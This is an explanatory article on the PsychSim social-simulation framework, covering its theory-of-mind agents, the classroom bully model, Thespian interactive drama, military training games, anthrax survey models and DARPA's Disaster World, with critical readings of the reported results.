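# PsychSim, a social simulation framework whose agents model each other's minds

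## How PsychSim agents reason: the classroom bully

PsychSim is open-source software for simulating how people and groups treat one another. Each person or group is represented by an agent, a program with weighted goals, beliefs about its surroundings, and a model of what each other agent believes and wants. David Pynadath and Stacy Marsella created PsychSim at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, whose *PsychSim* page lists their papers from 2004 to 2007. It is now based at the university's Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT), a Defense Department research center that opened in 1999 and is sponsored by the US Army. ICT's 2023 information sheet, *PsychSim*, lists Pynadath as project leader. By 2026, ICT's project page listed Nik Gurney.

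PsychSim's design combines theory of mind, an idea from psychology, with an idea from mathematics. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others and use them to predict behaviour. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun, 2024) describes its best-known test, in which a child watches Sally hide a marble and leave the room, sees Anne move it, and has to say where Sally will look for it.

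A PsychSim agent makes decisions by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of choosing actions over time when the state of the world is not fully known. A POMDP specifies the possible states, the actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Since the agent cannot see the state directly, it relies on a belief state, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states, which may be wrong. It typically assumes that other agents are solving POMDPs too. As Gurney, Marsella and colleagues explain in *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (2021), it predicts what they will do by applying its own solution method to the beliefs and goals it attributes to them.

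Many researchers instead wrote their agents' beliefs, desires and intentions as statements in formal logic. Marsella, Pynadath and Read, in *PsychSim* (2004), objected that logic often can't narrow several possible beliefs to one. If one boy bumps into another in a corridor, "it was an accident" and "he meant it" both fit the facts. Logic alone does not rank these explanations, but an agent that reasons with quantities can.

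Game theory does supply quantities, but its usual solution is an equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to what the others actually do. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) point out that methods built on equilibrium often assume that everyone knows everyone else's goals, while real people meet as strangers, misjudge each other and adjust as they go. A bully who wrongly thinks his teacher is lenient is not playing an equilibrium, and PsychSim has to be able to represent him.

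### The classroom and the lookahead

The standard example has four agents: a bully, his victim, a teacher trying to keep order, and the onlooking classmates, who are modeled as a single agent.

PsychSim describes the classroom with numerical state features. Each agent has a level of power. It also has a level of trust in each other agent, meaning how far it believes that agent's messages, and a level of support, meaning how far it is on that agent's side. Actions change these numbers. An act of violence changes power by an amount that depends on how strong the two parties were beforehand. The classmates can laugh at the victim, and the teacher can punish.

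A goal is a wish to push some feature up or down, or to see some action more or less often. The bully wants more power for himself, less for the victim and the teacher, and laughter from the classmates. His goal weights are numbers that say how much he cares about each of these. Marsella and colleagues get a sadistic bully from a heavy weight on the victim's loss of power and an attention-seeking one from a heavy weight on laughter, with no other change to the agent. (The software can also work backwards from desired behaviour to weights, a procedure known as fitting.)

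To choose, an agent simulates each of its options a limited number of steps ahead, including the others' responses, and takes the one with the highest value. In slightly simplified notation:

V(a) = g · b₀ + g · b₁ + … + g · b_N, where b₀ = T(b, a)

Here a is the action the agent is considering and b is its current belief state. T is the transition function, which gives the state the agent expects immediately after the action. The states b₁ to b_N are the ones it expects after each further step, as the others react. N is the horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, and g is the list of goal weights. The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. In the more recent version that Wu and colleagues used, later rewards count for less, but the formula has the same general form.

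The agent can go wrong because it looks only N steps ahead, so it misses anything that happens later, or because its starting beliefs, b, may be false.

### Minds inside minds

To work out b₁ and the states after it, the bully needs to predict what the teacher will do. He does this with a mental model of her, which is part of his own beliefs and contains the beliefs, goals and way of acting he attributes to her. Her beliefs include beliefs about him, which include beliefs about her, and this nesting could continue without end. The classroom model limits it to two levels, which is about as deep as "the teacher believes that the bully believes the teacher to be weak."

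All the agents in the 2004 classroom choose by lookahead, but a second simplification reduces the computation this takes: each agent assumes that the others hardly look ahead at all. The bully, for example, assumes that the teacher follows a rule such as "if he attacks, punish him". Marsella and colleagues deliberately made the agents systematically wrong about each other for two reasons. Following a rule takes less computation than simulating another agent's lookahead, which requires working through all of that agent's options as well. They also argue that the error is realistic because people reason less deeply about others than about themselves, but they cite no data for this.

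Later work relaxed this. In *Modeling Appraisal in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Si, Marsella and Pynadath describe agents that simulate each other's lookahead to a fixed number of steps. When such an agent holds several mental models of the same person, by default it acts as if the most probable one were true.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose an attack raises the bully's power by 0.1, lowers the victim's by 0.2 and gets one laugh. A normal teacher then punishes the bully, which lowers his power by 0.3, for a net loss of 0.2. Only the total change over one round counts, so doing nothing is worth zero.

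| Bully's weights (own power, victim's loss, laughter) | Teacher he expects | Own power | Victim's loss | Laughter | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | punishes | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | punishes | −0.16 | +0.02 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | never punishes | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.20 |

The attention-seeker in the first row attacks even though he is sure he will be punished, because he values the laugh more than he minds the punishment. The power-seeker in the second row refrains. In the third row the power-seeker has the same goals but attacks, because his opinion of the teacher has changed. If that opinion is wrong, he will still hit someone before he is punished and ends up at −0.04 after all.

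### Deciding whether to believe a message

Because agents' behavior depends so much on their beliefs, they have a reason to try to change each other's beliefs. A PsychSim message has a source, recipients, a subject, content and possibly overhearers. For example, the teacher might tell the bully that the principal will punish violence. The bully decides whether to believe this using a weighted sum of five factors that Marsella and colleagues drew from social psychology.

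- **Consistency with the past.** The agent goes back to the start with two sets of beliefs, one that includes the message and one that does not, and replays events under each. It adds up how much every observed action was worth to whoever performed it. If people's past behaviour makes more sense with the message than without it, that counts in favour.
- **Self-interest.** The agent compares the future it can expect under each set of beliefs, and leans towards the more pleasant one. This is wishful thinking, and it is there deliberately.
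- **The speaker's self-interest.** The agent runs the same comparison with the speaker's supposed goals. A speaker who stands to gain a lot meets more resistance.
- **Trust.** This is a running record of whether the agent accepted the speaker's earlier messages.
- **Support.** This is a running record of whether the speaker's earlier actions served the agent's goals.

The 2004 paper describes trust and support as tie-breakers when the other factors are inconclusive, but it also combines all five factors in one weighted sum, so how much trust and support count in practice depends on the weights the user picks. The consistency measure also has a weakness, because it adds up the value of what each actor did without subtracting the value of the alternatives. A belief that makes every option look attractive to the actor can therefore outscore one that singles out the option he took.

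Pynadath and Marsella's slides, *Modeling the Role of Theory of Mind in Social Interaction and Influence*, illustrate the factors with a wartime example. The invading coalition sends an Iraqi soldier a message that Saddam Hussein cares more about himself than about the Iraqi people. The message fits any selfishness the soldier has seen in Saddam but conflicts with any generosity. It is bad news for the soldier because it means his leader is worse than he thought. The coalition also has an obvious motive for sending it, since the Iraqi army would be weaker if the soldier went home to his family.

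Agents can benefit from lying under this mechanism. Suppose a classmate who enjoys fights tells the power-seeking bully, who holds back because he expects punishment, that the teacher never punishes anyone. Believing this would raise the bully's best prospect from zero to +0.20, so self-interest counts in the message's favour. Any punishments he remembers count against it, as does the classmate's motive if the bully's model of him includes the taste for fights. If the factors together still favour the message, the bully attacks and the classmate gets what he wanted.

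The classmate can foresee all this because he evaluates sending a message by lookahead, as he does any other action. The value formula does not penalize false messages, so a modeller who wants honest agents has to give them a goal of honesty. Trust does little to discourage lying either, because it rises when the recipient accepts a message, whether or not the message is true. A successful lie therefore makes the recipient more likely to accept the next one.

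### When threats deter

Marsella and colleagues chose bullying partly because psychologists had already explained it in terms of what children think about other children. That research includes work on hostile attributional style, the habit of reading ordinary playground behaviour as meant to hurt, and on outcome expectancies, which are what a child has learned to expect from aggression. Bullies who are not themselves victims expect aggression to work but do not read hostility into everything. Children who are both aggressive and victimised tend to see hostility but have no firm expectation about what aggression will bring. Passive victims see hostility and expect aggression to go badly.

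PsychSim can represent both factors. A hostile style is a tendency to adopt mental models in which the other child's goal is to hurt you, and an outcome expectancy is V in the lookahead formula.

In the 2004 runs, the bully could gain power and popularity. When he cared about them equally, a threat to punish him alone did not stop him, because he still expected to gain popularity with his classmates. Threatening to punish the whole class stopped him, because he then expected the attack to make him unpopular. When he cared mainly about power, even the threat to the whole class failed.

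The model produced all of these outcomes, and nobody observed them in children. They also depend on easily overlooked quantities. In the worked example the power-seeker gave way to an ordinary punishment, while in the 2004 runs the power-minded bully held out against a threat to the whole class. Changing the size of the punishment is enough to produce a reversal like that. If the invented penalty is cut from 0.3 to 0.05, attacking is worth +0.16 to the power-seeker, or +0.06 if fear keeps his classmates from laughing, so he attacks either way. The 2004 paper reports no classroom data that would fix such a number, and it suggests varying the scenario systematically to look for interventions that hold up across many versions. That seems the right way to use the model, because a teacher who decided to punish the whole class based on a single run would be relying on one arbitrary setting.

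### How many teachers a bully has to imagine

If the bully is unsure what the teacher wants, he needs several candidate models of her, and the work of tracking them grows steeply with their number. In *Minimal Mental Models* (2007), Pynadath and Marsella asked how many of these models he could do without.

The simplified classroom has a bully, a victim, one onlooker and a teacher. The bully's weights set how much he values his own power, the onlooker's approval and the victim's loss. The teacher's weights set how much she values the power of each of the three students, so one teacher may be fair while another favors one student. If each set of three weights adds up to 1 and varies in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible bullies and 66 possible teachers. Steps of 0.01 would give 5,151 of each.

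The teacher has seven options: she can do nothing, or she can scold or punish the bully, the onlooker or the entire class. Her policy specifies which option she will take in each of four situations, defined by whether the bully attacks and whether the onlooker laughs, so there are 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies. To predict her, the bully simulates her trying every policy, working out how he and the onlooker would best respond to each, and choosing the one that best serves her goals. This simulated teacher reasons far more thoroughly than the rule-following teacher in the 2004 classroom.

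Across all 4,356 pairings of a bully with a teacher, the teachers chose only 8 of the 2,401 policies. Most of the others make no sense given what bullies want. For instance, no bully likes being punished, so a teacher gains nothing by punishing him when he behaves and not when he attacks.

Pynadath and Marsella then thinned out the 66 candidate teachers in two ways. The first is to go through the candidates one at a time and keep each only if she would behave differently from all those already on the list. The second is to keep a candidate only if mistaking her for one already on the list would give the bully a lower expected utility (his V) than having the right model of her.

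| Number of bully types | Models needed to tell behaviours apart | Models needed to lose no utility |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 5 | 2 |
| 47 | 5 | 4 |

Four or five models capture every difference in behaviour that a given bully could meet, and two to four are enough for him to choose as well as he would with all 66. The distinctions he can drop depend on what he cares about. A bully who wants only to hurt the victim can ignore whether he will be punished, but he still needs to know whether the onlooker will be, because the onlooker's laughter adds to the harm.

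Bullies that accept some loss of expected utility can drop more models of the teacher. If they accept a 10 per cent loss, seven of the 66 types need only one model, which amounts to not modelling the teacher at all. One type still needs four models at a tolerance of 25 per cent. Fourteen types need more than one model even at 100 per cent, because the wrong model can leave them with negative utility.

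Pynadath and Marsella acknowledge that the exact figures are specific to this scenario. The scenario is also an easy one, since it lasts for one exchange and the teacher and the onlooker know exactly what type of bully they face. The bully must work through all 66 candidates before he can discard most of them, so discarding them reduces computation only later, when he updates his beliefs and makes decisions. The experiment produced a testable prediction that attention-seeking bullies benefit less from a detailed model of the teacher than other bullies do. Pynadath and Marsella proposed checking such patterns against data on real children but did not do so in the paper.

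The idea did carry over into how people build PsychSim models. According to the 2021 survey by Gurney and colleagues, an agent's mental models are usually more abstract than the agents they represent, and modellers can simplify them by leaving out variables that barely affect the utility of the agent doing the modelling. Because a simplified model will sometimes predict the other agent's action wrongly, PsychSim usually has the imagined agent choose by a softmax rule, which gives better actions a higher probability rather than assuming the agent always takes the best one.

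## Thespian: turning scripts into interactive characters for training

The bully in PsychSim's classroom acts according to the weights his modeller gave him. Someone writing an interactive story instead begins with what a character should do in a scene and needs to find weights that produce that behavior. The same weights should keep him in character when the user does something she didn't plan for, and she usually wants to guide the direction of the story as well. Writing out every possibility by hand is impractical. In the doctoral thesis *Thespian*, Si (2010) calculates that a user with ten reasonable moves at each of five turns can produce 100,000 different sequences of actions.

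In *Thespian*, Si, Marsella and Pynadath (2005) had already proposed getting the goal weights from ordinary scripts. Earlier interactive dramas relied heavily on programmers. *Façade*, for example, was built from short patterns of interaction called beats, and programmers worked out by hand how the user could influence each one. In Thespian, which runs on top of PsychSim, the author writes a few linear versions of the story, and a fitting procedure looks for goal weights under which each character would choose to act as written. When the user departs from the script, the characters keep choosing their actions by lookahead with the same weights. A programmer still has to define the possible actions and their effects first.

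### The young man in the café

Thespian was first used in the Tactical Language Training System, a game that taught soldiers a foreign language and the manners that go with it. The user plays an American sergeant and speaks Arabic to the characters. In the first scene, the sergeant enters a village café to find out who runs the town, so that he can discuss aid. An old man there is inclined to help, but a young man is worried about the town's safety. If the sergeant asks his question without introducing himself, the young man cuts in, demands to know who he is and asks whether he is from the CIA.

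The young man has three goals, and the author's first guess at their weights is 0.5 for safety, 0.25 for being likable and 0.25 for following social norms. The sergeant is polite in one of the two scripts and leaves out some courtesy in the other.

1. The program takes one character and one script, and holds the other characters' goals fixed.
2. It plays through the script, updating the state of the world after each action.
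3. At each action by the chosen character, it runs his lookahead for that action and for every alternative, with his goal weights left as unknowns. Each comparison gives a constraint: the scripted action must be worth at least as much to him as the alternative.
4. It merges the constraints from all the scripts. Each one rules out some combinations of weights.
5. If several combinations remain, it takes the one closest to the author's guess, or the author picks one.

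Two constraints for the young man might look like this. The effects are invented, and each is the total change he expects over his lookahead.

| Situation | Action | Safety | Likable | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant has not introduced himself | Challenge him (scripted) | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sergeant has not introduced himself | Answer him | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Sergeant has introduced himself | Answer him (scripted) | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
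| Sergeant has introduced himself | Challenge him | +0.02 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Write s, l and n for the weights on safety, being likable and norms. The rude script requires 0.2s − 0.1l − 0.1n ≥ −0.1s + 0.3l + 0.2n, which simplifies to

0.3s ≥ 0.4l + 0.3n

and the polite script requires

0.4l + 0.5n ≥ 0.02s.

The author's guess doesn't fit the rude script, since 0.15 is less than 0.175. A young man who cared only about safety would fit that script but not the polite one. With these effects, raising safety to 0.54 and splitting the rest equally would be enough to fit both. The real scripts produced a more lopsided character, with weights of 1.0 for safety and 0.05 for each of the other goals. Only the proportions matter, so safety makes up about 91 per cent of the total weight. The old man's weights were 0.5 for safety, 0.5 for norms and 0.1 for being likable.

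Sometimes no weights satisfy every constraint. That would happen if a third script had the young man answer the same rude stranger in the same circumstances. It can also happen when the author has locked some weights. In Si's version of *Little Red Riding Hood*, eating Red would raise the wolf's score for not starving from 0 to 0.5, but a nearby woodcutter would kill the wolf, dropping its score for being alive from 1 to 0. For the wolf to eat her, not starving has to matter at least twice as much as staying alive, so fitting fails if the author has fixed the weights otherwise.

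In 2005, when the fitting failed, the author had to change the script or the story's rules and try again. Si, Marsella and Riedl (2008), in *Integrating Story-Centric and Character-Centric Processes for Authoring Interactive Drama*, automated part of the repair. Their program fits the characters to the first action of a plot outline, then to the first two, and so on until it fails, which shows roughly where the problem is. For example, no weights give Red a reason to tell the wolf about Granny the moment they meet, so the program tries inserting small talk, which builds rapport between them. If no existing action works, it proposes a change of belief, such as Red coming to think the wolf trustworthy. The author then has to invent an event that would cause the change, perhaps a woodcutter vouching for the wolf.

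### Turns, and minds that look ahead

PsychSim's original fitting procedure assumed that agents act in a fixed order, which does not suit conversations where people interrupt each other. Thespian gives each character a level of arousal that events can raise, and the most aroused character who wants to speak goes next. For example, when a stranger asks a sensitive question without having introduced himself, the young man's arousal rises enough for him to take the old man's turn. The lookahead and the fitting therefore both have to predict who will speak next before predicting what that character will say.

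By 2010 Si had also given the characters goals of following conversational norms. A greeting, for instance, creates an obligation to return it. In a scene with Pashto-speaking children, a sergeant who values these norms chats before asking for their parents' names. With more weight on gathering information, he ignores a boy's question and asks him the name of the town.

Thespian's characters also expect each other to look ahead, whereas the agents in the 2004 classroom expected each other to follow simple rules. This means the author doesn't have to write rules for each story, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of characters, actions, steps and nesting levels. Si's characters usually look three steps ahead, with three levels of nesting. Even with two or three characters in a scene, each can have no more than about twenty actions.

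### Moving characters between stories

Si and colleagues tried the fitted café scene with sergeants ranging from very rude to excessively polite, and judged that the characters stayed consistent. They report no outside raters. They also fitted the Grimms' tale of the fisherman and his wife, in which an enchanted fish grants the greedy wife one wish after another until she asks to be God. The fitted wife has heavy weights on comfort, safety and being better than others, while most of the fisherman's weight is on being loved.

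Because a character's personality consists entirely of goals and weights, an author can move it from one story to another. When the old man from the café played the fish, he granted every request. When the fisherman played the young man, the sergeant could be less than polite and nobody questioned him. After Si and colleagues gave the fish the old man's social goals at a high weight, it greeted the fisherman and introduced itself before asking him to put it back in the water.

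In one case, Si and colleagues gave the wife the goals that had made the fisherman content. They expected her to stop asking for things, but she kept asking. She now wanted above all to be loved, the story's rules counted an accepted request as a sign of love, and she believed her husband would accept any request. They fixed this by changing the rules so that her self-esteem fell when he went to the fish on her behalf. An author who moves a character therefore still has to check how the new story's actions affect the character's goals, and fixing a problem there may again take a programmer.

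According to Si, people had used Thespian to create nearly a hundred characters in more than thirty interactive stories by 2010. This is decent evidence that the method works across stories, but it doesn't show how much effort fitting saves, which the 2005 paper left for later evaluation.

### Consistent characters, wayward plots

Fitting gives each character plausible motives, but it doesn't ensure that their choices make a good story. To find problems before real users did, Si had the program simulate users playing Red, which produced 2,456 possible paths over five rounds when Red believed the wolf was good. In one of the simulated stories, everyone acts in character but the climax is lost. The hunter reaches Red and the wolf and would have killed the wolf, but Red keeps talking to him, and the wolf runs away during the conversation.

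An author could simply order the hunter to do what the plot needs, even when that goes against his motives. Si ran an online experiment to see what effect this has. The 286 participants, all in the United States, watched an animated *Little Red Riding Hood* and imagined they were the user playing the wolf. Si designed one version to build through several exciting moments to a climax, and another to have just two peaks of excitement. Each version had an intact variant, in which Red tells the wolf where Granny lives, and a broken one, in which the hunter tells him despite wanting him dead. Afterwards the participants chose which of two curves better described the wolf's dramatic experience.

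| Intended experience | Characters' motives | Participants | Chose several peaks | Chose two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several peaks | Consistent | 76 | 66% | 34% |
| Several peaks | Inconsistent | 67 | 54% | 46% |
| Two peaks | Consistent | 69 | 55% | 45% |
| Two peaks | Inconsistent | 74 | 36% | 64% |

Si reports both effects of inconsistency as statistically significant (p = 0.04 for the several-peaks story and below 0.01 for the other), but the test statistics are too large for an ordinary comparison of two samples. The percentages and group sizes give p-values of about 0.14 and 0.03 instead. With the two stories pooled, 39 per cent chose two peaks when the motives were consistent and 55 per cent when they were not (p < 0.01), so the effect is probably real.

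Whether it is harmful is less clear. Si's explanation is that the hunter's betrayal becomes a dramatic moment itself, which spoils a story meant to have several peaks. But in the story meant to have two peaks, the broken variant gave more people the intended experience than the intact one. The comprehension questions provide a better argument for consistency. Participants who saw the betrayal were much less sure that the hunter would kill the wolf given the chance, so an author who needs the audience to understand the hunter has a reason to keep him in character.

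### The director

Si uses a director agent to keep the plot on course. It monitors the whole story and steers it towards goals that the author sets, such as "Red gives Granny the cake before the wolf eats either of them". The director simulates what the characters and the user will do over the next several steps. If it predicts that a goal will be violated, it first looks for new weights that would make a character act differently but still fit the author's scripts and everything the character has done so far. If that fails, it looks for a change of belief or circumstance that would work, and for an event that could plausibly have caused the change out of the user's sight. For example, if the plot needs Red to kill the wolf, and she would do so only if she thought she was stronger than him, the director can decide that the hunter gave her a gun earlier, provided that this would have been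 in character for him.

The director cannot change the user's weights, so it can influence the user only through events. In one example, the director predicts that the user, playing the wolf, will eat Red too early, so it moves the hunter within sight. By default, character takes priority over plot, though the author can loosen this.

Si evaluated the director with simulated users rather than people. The simulated user, either talkative or quiet, played the wolf for 25 rounds, and the hunter started either near or far away. The author's goals fixed the order of the main events and set deadlines for two of them. The stories almost never met these goals without the director, but 70 to 80 per cent did with it, across ten samples of 200 to 450 stories for each combination of user and hunter's starting position. When Si added a rule that the wolf must not eat Red before step 90, the success rate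 was 17 per cent without the director and 81 per cent with it, in much smaller samples.

The director failed almost completely with a different set of goals. These required the wolf to eat Red before entering Granny's house, but set a deadline only for entering the house. Because the director looks only a limited number of steps ahead, it could detect the conflict too late to fix it.

The simulated wolf was itself a Thespian agent, which chose at random among actions that suited its goals. This favors the director, which predicts users with the same kind of model. Real users who explore out of curiosity or try to break the story would probably lower the success rate. Meeting the author's goals also requires only that the right events happen in the right order and on time, so people might still find the story dull.

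### Negotiators, cities and risky behaviour

Neither of Si's evaluations measured learning. The best evidence on whether people learn from a PsychSim training game comes from BiLAT, in which a US Army officer negotiates with residents of an Iraqi town. *BiLAT* (Kim, Hill and colleagues, 2009) describes a scenario about an unsafe hospital. If the officer talks to one of the hospital's doctors before seeing her boss, an administrator named Aziz, Aziz takes offence.

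Hand-written rules control the conversation, including how much a character trusts the officer. PsychSim is used only for the formal bargaining, where its agent makes, accepts and rejects offers. The agent puts one weight on its own satisfaction with the deal and another on the officer's. Each further gain adds less to its own satisfaction, so even a hard bargainer, which weights its own side heavily, eventually starts offering things the officer wants, unless the officer gives in first. The agent can consider how a deal would affect third parties, but the developers prevented them from acting.

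Thirty-one soldiers at Fort Drum spent most of a day on the game. They had a briefing, about 90 minutes of practice in pairs and up to about 90 minutes alone. Before and after, they rated possible responses to nine situations, and their score was the correlation between their ratings and those of four experts. Only soldiers who had never negotiated in a non-Western culture improved significantly. Before training, the non-commissioned officers without such experience scored below everyone else, but afterwards the groups no longer differed significantly.

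The study had no comparison group, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the gain could not be credited to BiLAT alone. Taking the test twice may have helped, and people with unusually low first scores tend to score closer to the average the second time anyway. Even a gain caused by the game would reveal little about PsychSim, because the soldiers also had rule-based conversations, a coach that gave hints during meetings and a tutor that went over their mistakes afterwards. Isolating the agents' contribution would require comparing the game with a version that has a simpler bargaining partner but is otherwise identical.

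PsychSim has a larger role in UrbanSim, which trains Army commanders for counterinsurgency and stability operations. In *UrbanSim*, McAlinden, Gordon and colleagues use PsychSim to simulate the attitudes and actions of groups and individuals across a city. According to ICT, the School for Command Preparation and the Command and General Staff College have used the game in courses, and operational units have used it to practise staff coordination. This adoption shows that the Army found the game usable, but it doesn't measure learning. A before-and-after test like BiLAT's could not isolate the simulated city's contribution either, because UrbanSim also includes an intelligent tutor.

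The last of the training games, SOLVE, is about avoiding risky behaviour. ICT's project page lists it among PsychSim's applications but gives no results for it and no description of what the agents do.

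## Simulated residents facing an anthrax attack and hurricanes

A government preparing for a disaster wants to know what its own residents would do. Simulating that is harder than making a city believable enough to train a commander, as UrbanSim does. In *Semi-Automated Construction of Decision-Theoretic Models of Human Behavior* (2016), Pynadath, Rosoff and John tried to build agents that would give the same answers as 433 Seattle residents in a survey about an imaginary anthrax attack. Pynadath later worked on a project that began with simulated residents instead of real ones. A team at the University of Southern California invented a society threatened by hurricanes, and outside researchers had to work out from its data why its residents behaved as they did.

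### Turning survey answers into agents

The Seattle respondents watched five fictional news reports, which followed the attack from its first hours to two years later, and answered questions after each one. The survey's designers particularly wanted to know whether people would stay, leave for a while or leave for good. Pynadath and colleagues used only the answers given after the first report. They tried to predict how strongly each person agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that they would leave the Seattle area for at least a short time.

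Each respondent has an agent whose beliefs come from 13 survey items, such as whether the attack poses a serious risk to them and whether they could pay their bills after missing one paycheck. Answers from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 become probabilities of 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent that the statement is true.

The goal weights come from respondents' rankings of five objectives: safety from crime, financial stability, their own survival, the survival of family and friends, and "other", which the model ignores. Each weight is 6 minus the rank, so a first choice gets 5 and a third choice gets 3. This treats the gaps between ranks as equal, so two people with the same ranking get the same weights even if one cares about almost nothing except survival and the other barely prefers it to financial stability.

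Thespian's fitting procedure takes the effects of actions as given and estimates goal weights, whereas here the weights come from the survey and the unknown is what people think their actions would cause. Nobody had asked the respondents how much an antibiotic would reduce their risk, or whether they would lose their job if they left. Pynadath and colleagues therefore asked the social scientists who had run the survey to propose cause-and-effect links.

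A link from an action to a belief has a value of −1, 0 or +1. Changing one's routine, taking precautions outdoors and taking the antibiotic each count −1 towards being at serious risk, while continuing to go to work or school counts +1. The program maps the possible totals, from −3 to +1, onto the same five probabilities. An agent that takes all three precautions and stops going to work expects a 10 per cent chance of serious risk. The chance rises to 25 per cent if it takes all three but keeps going to work, and to 90 per cent if it goes to work without taking any.

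Further links run from the beliefs to the four goals. For instance, being at serious risk makes survival less likely. When several links lead to the same goal, the program combines their probabilities with the formula 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, so every extra link makes the goal more likely to be met, even one that experts meant as a bad sign. The survival of family and friends has five links. If all five are at a neutral 50 per cent, the goal is already 97 per cent likely to be met, and changing any one of them has little effect.

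The agent then looks two steps ahead, considering first whether to leave or stay and then how it would behave in that place. For the second step, the program uses the respondent's survey answers, such as whether they would take the antibiotic, instead of predicting them. The modeled decision to leave therefore depends on what else the person said they would do, as well as on their beliefs and goals.

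A softmax rule turns the values of the two options into a probability of leaving:

P(leave) = e^(10·V(leave)) / (e^(10·V(leave)) + e^(10·V(stay)))

If leaving is worth 0.11 more than staying, the probability of leaving is about 75 per cent, which corresponds to an answer of 4. If it is worth 0.22 more, the probability is about 90 per cent, or an answer of 5.

These agents don't model anyone else's mind. They represent government help as a statement that is more or less likely to be true, and family members only as a goal, so they cannot reason about whether neighbours will block the roads or whether officials are hiding something. The study therefore tests PsychSim's decision-making but not its theory of mind.

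### How good is a 94 per cent match?

The links can be set in more than 10²⁶⁰ ways, too many to try, so Pynadath and colleagues listed 10 changes to the experts' first model. One made leaving dangerous because of the crowds, and another removed the assumption that moving away for good helps a person find a full-time job. Each change could be on or off, which gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models. The program ran every model on every respondent.

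None did better than the first model, which gave the right answer for 127 of the 433 people (29 per cent). The residents of a simulated city don't all need to see cause and effect in the same way, so Pynadath and colleagues built up a set of models. They started with the first model, added the one that matched the most remaining people, and repeated this until no model matched anyone new. Five models covered 326 people (75 per cent), ten covered 391 (90 per cent) and 17 covered 407 (94 per cent).

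This coverage is less impressive than it sounds because a person counts as covered if any of the chosen models gives their answer, and there are only five possible answers. Five models, each giving a different one of these answers for everyone, would cover the entire population of any city without containing any information about anthrax.

The paper's table of the first model's predictions allows a comparison of the two approaches. The table is incomplete, covering only 406 of the 433 people and 126 of the 127 correct predictions, but it still gives a minimum for how well fixed answers would do.

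| Number of models | People covered by the chosen PsychSim models | People covered by fixed answers (3, then 4, 5, 2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | at least 125 |
| 2 | 204 | at least 243 |
| 3 | 248 | at least 327 |
| 4 | 291 | at least 394 |
| 5 | 326 | all 433 |

The first model is about as accurate as always guessing 3, because it treats most people as nearly indifferent between leaving and staying and so predicts a 3 for 297 of the 406. When more models and more fixed answers are added, the fixed answers do better, and three of them together match more people than five PsychSim models do. The 94 per cent figure is therefore no evidence that the models capture how the respondents think. Pynadath and colleagues also chose the models using the same answers they tested them against, and they devised some of the variations after looking at people whom earlier models had missed.

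They may also have misread the first model's errors. They concluded that it made people much too willing to leave, so they looked for reasons to stay. The model did miss everyone who answered 1 or 2, but in the printed table it overstates willingness to leave for 112 people and understates it for 168, including 83 of the 84 who most strongly agreed that they would go.

A later survey asked 466 residents of the San Francisco area about a similar scenario, so the models could be tested on people whose answers had not been used to choose them. The first model matched 139 residents (30 per cent), and at least one of the first five matched 306 (66 per cent, down from 75). Pynadath and colleagues found the 30 per cent match encouraging, but they do not report how often San Franciscans gave each answer, so it could again be no better than guessing the same answer for everyone.

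A tougher test would use a person's answers after the first news report to pick a single model of that person, then predict their answers after the later reports. The Seattle survey includes those later answers, but it did not repeat all the questions about beliefs, and Pynadath and colleagues left the later rounds for future work.

The models may be more useful for finding questions that a survey left out. Some respondents said they would take every precaution and still wanted to leave, which makes sense if they doubted that the precautions would work. Of the 26 people no model matched, 19 favoured staying. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that many people are attached to their homes, which neither the survey nor the model covered. The next survey could include questions about trust in the precautions and attachment to home.

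### A society with known causes

Researchers who study real people have no complete list of causes to check such explanations against. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, created the Ground Truth program to address this problem. According to DARPA's *GT* page, researchers knew little about how accurate social science models were, or whether the connections they found were causal. The program had four teams build artificial societies, whose causes were known because the teams had programmed them, and had other teams study those societies from outside.

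The University of Southern California used PsychSim to build the society that faces hurricanes. Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022) call it Disaster World in *Does big data serve policy?*. They belonged to the University of Chicago team, one of two teams that studied all four societies throughout the program.

Disaster World has 16 regions and runs in a daily cycle. When a hurricane threatens, residents decide whether to evacuate, go to a shelter, go home or stay where they are. They care about things like their own and their family's health, and they act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. Fixed rules determine how much danger the storm brings to each region and person.

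Disaster World also restores the theory of mind that the anthrax agents lacked. Residents have to take other residents and a government into account, and they can be wrong about them as well as about the storm. One resident's sense of the danger can also influence others in the same social network. An outside observer can therefore see an evacuation but not the mistaken belief that may have prompted it.

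The contest had three rounds, called challenges, each with three tests (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022, *The Ground Truth program*).

1. In the explain test, the research teams drew a diagram of the society's variables, with an arrow wherever one variable directly affected another.
2. In the predict test, they answered questions about the society's future, including what would happen if something changed.
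3. In the prescribe test, they proposed ways to bring about a desired result, and the builders tried these out in the simulation.

The research teams could not talk to the builders directly. They sent requests for surveys, experiments or other data to an evaluation team, which included staff of Sandia National Laboratories and relayed messages between the two sides. The evaluators graded the research teams' diagrams by comparing them with the builders' own. In the builders' diagrams, an arrow from A to B means that the program uses A to calculate B.

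Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2022), in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?*, published the scores. These are the ones for Disaster World:

| Team | Challenge | Variables found | Causal links found | Proposed links that were correct | Predictions in acceptable range | Prescriptions in acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 1 | 62% | 13% | 23% | 25% | 87% |
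| Chicago | 2 | 42% | 17% | 24% | 13% | 40% |
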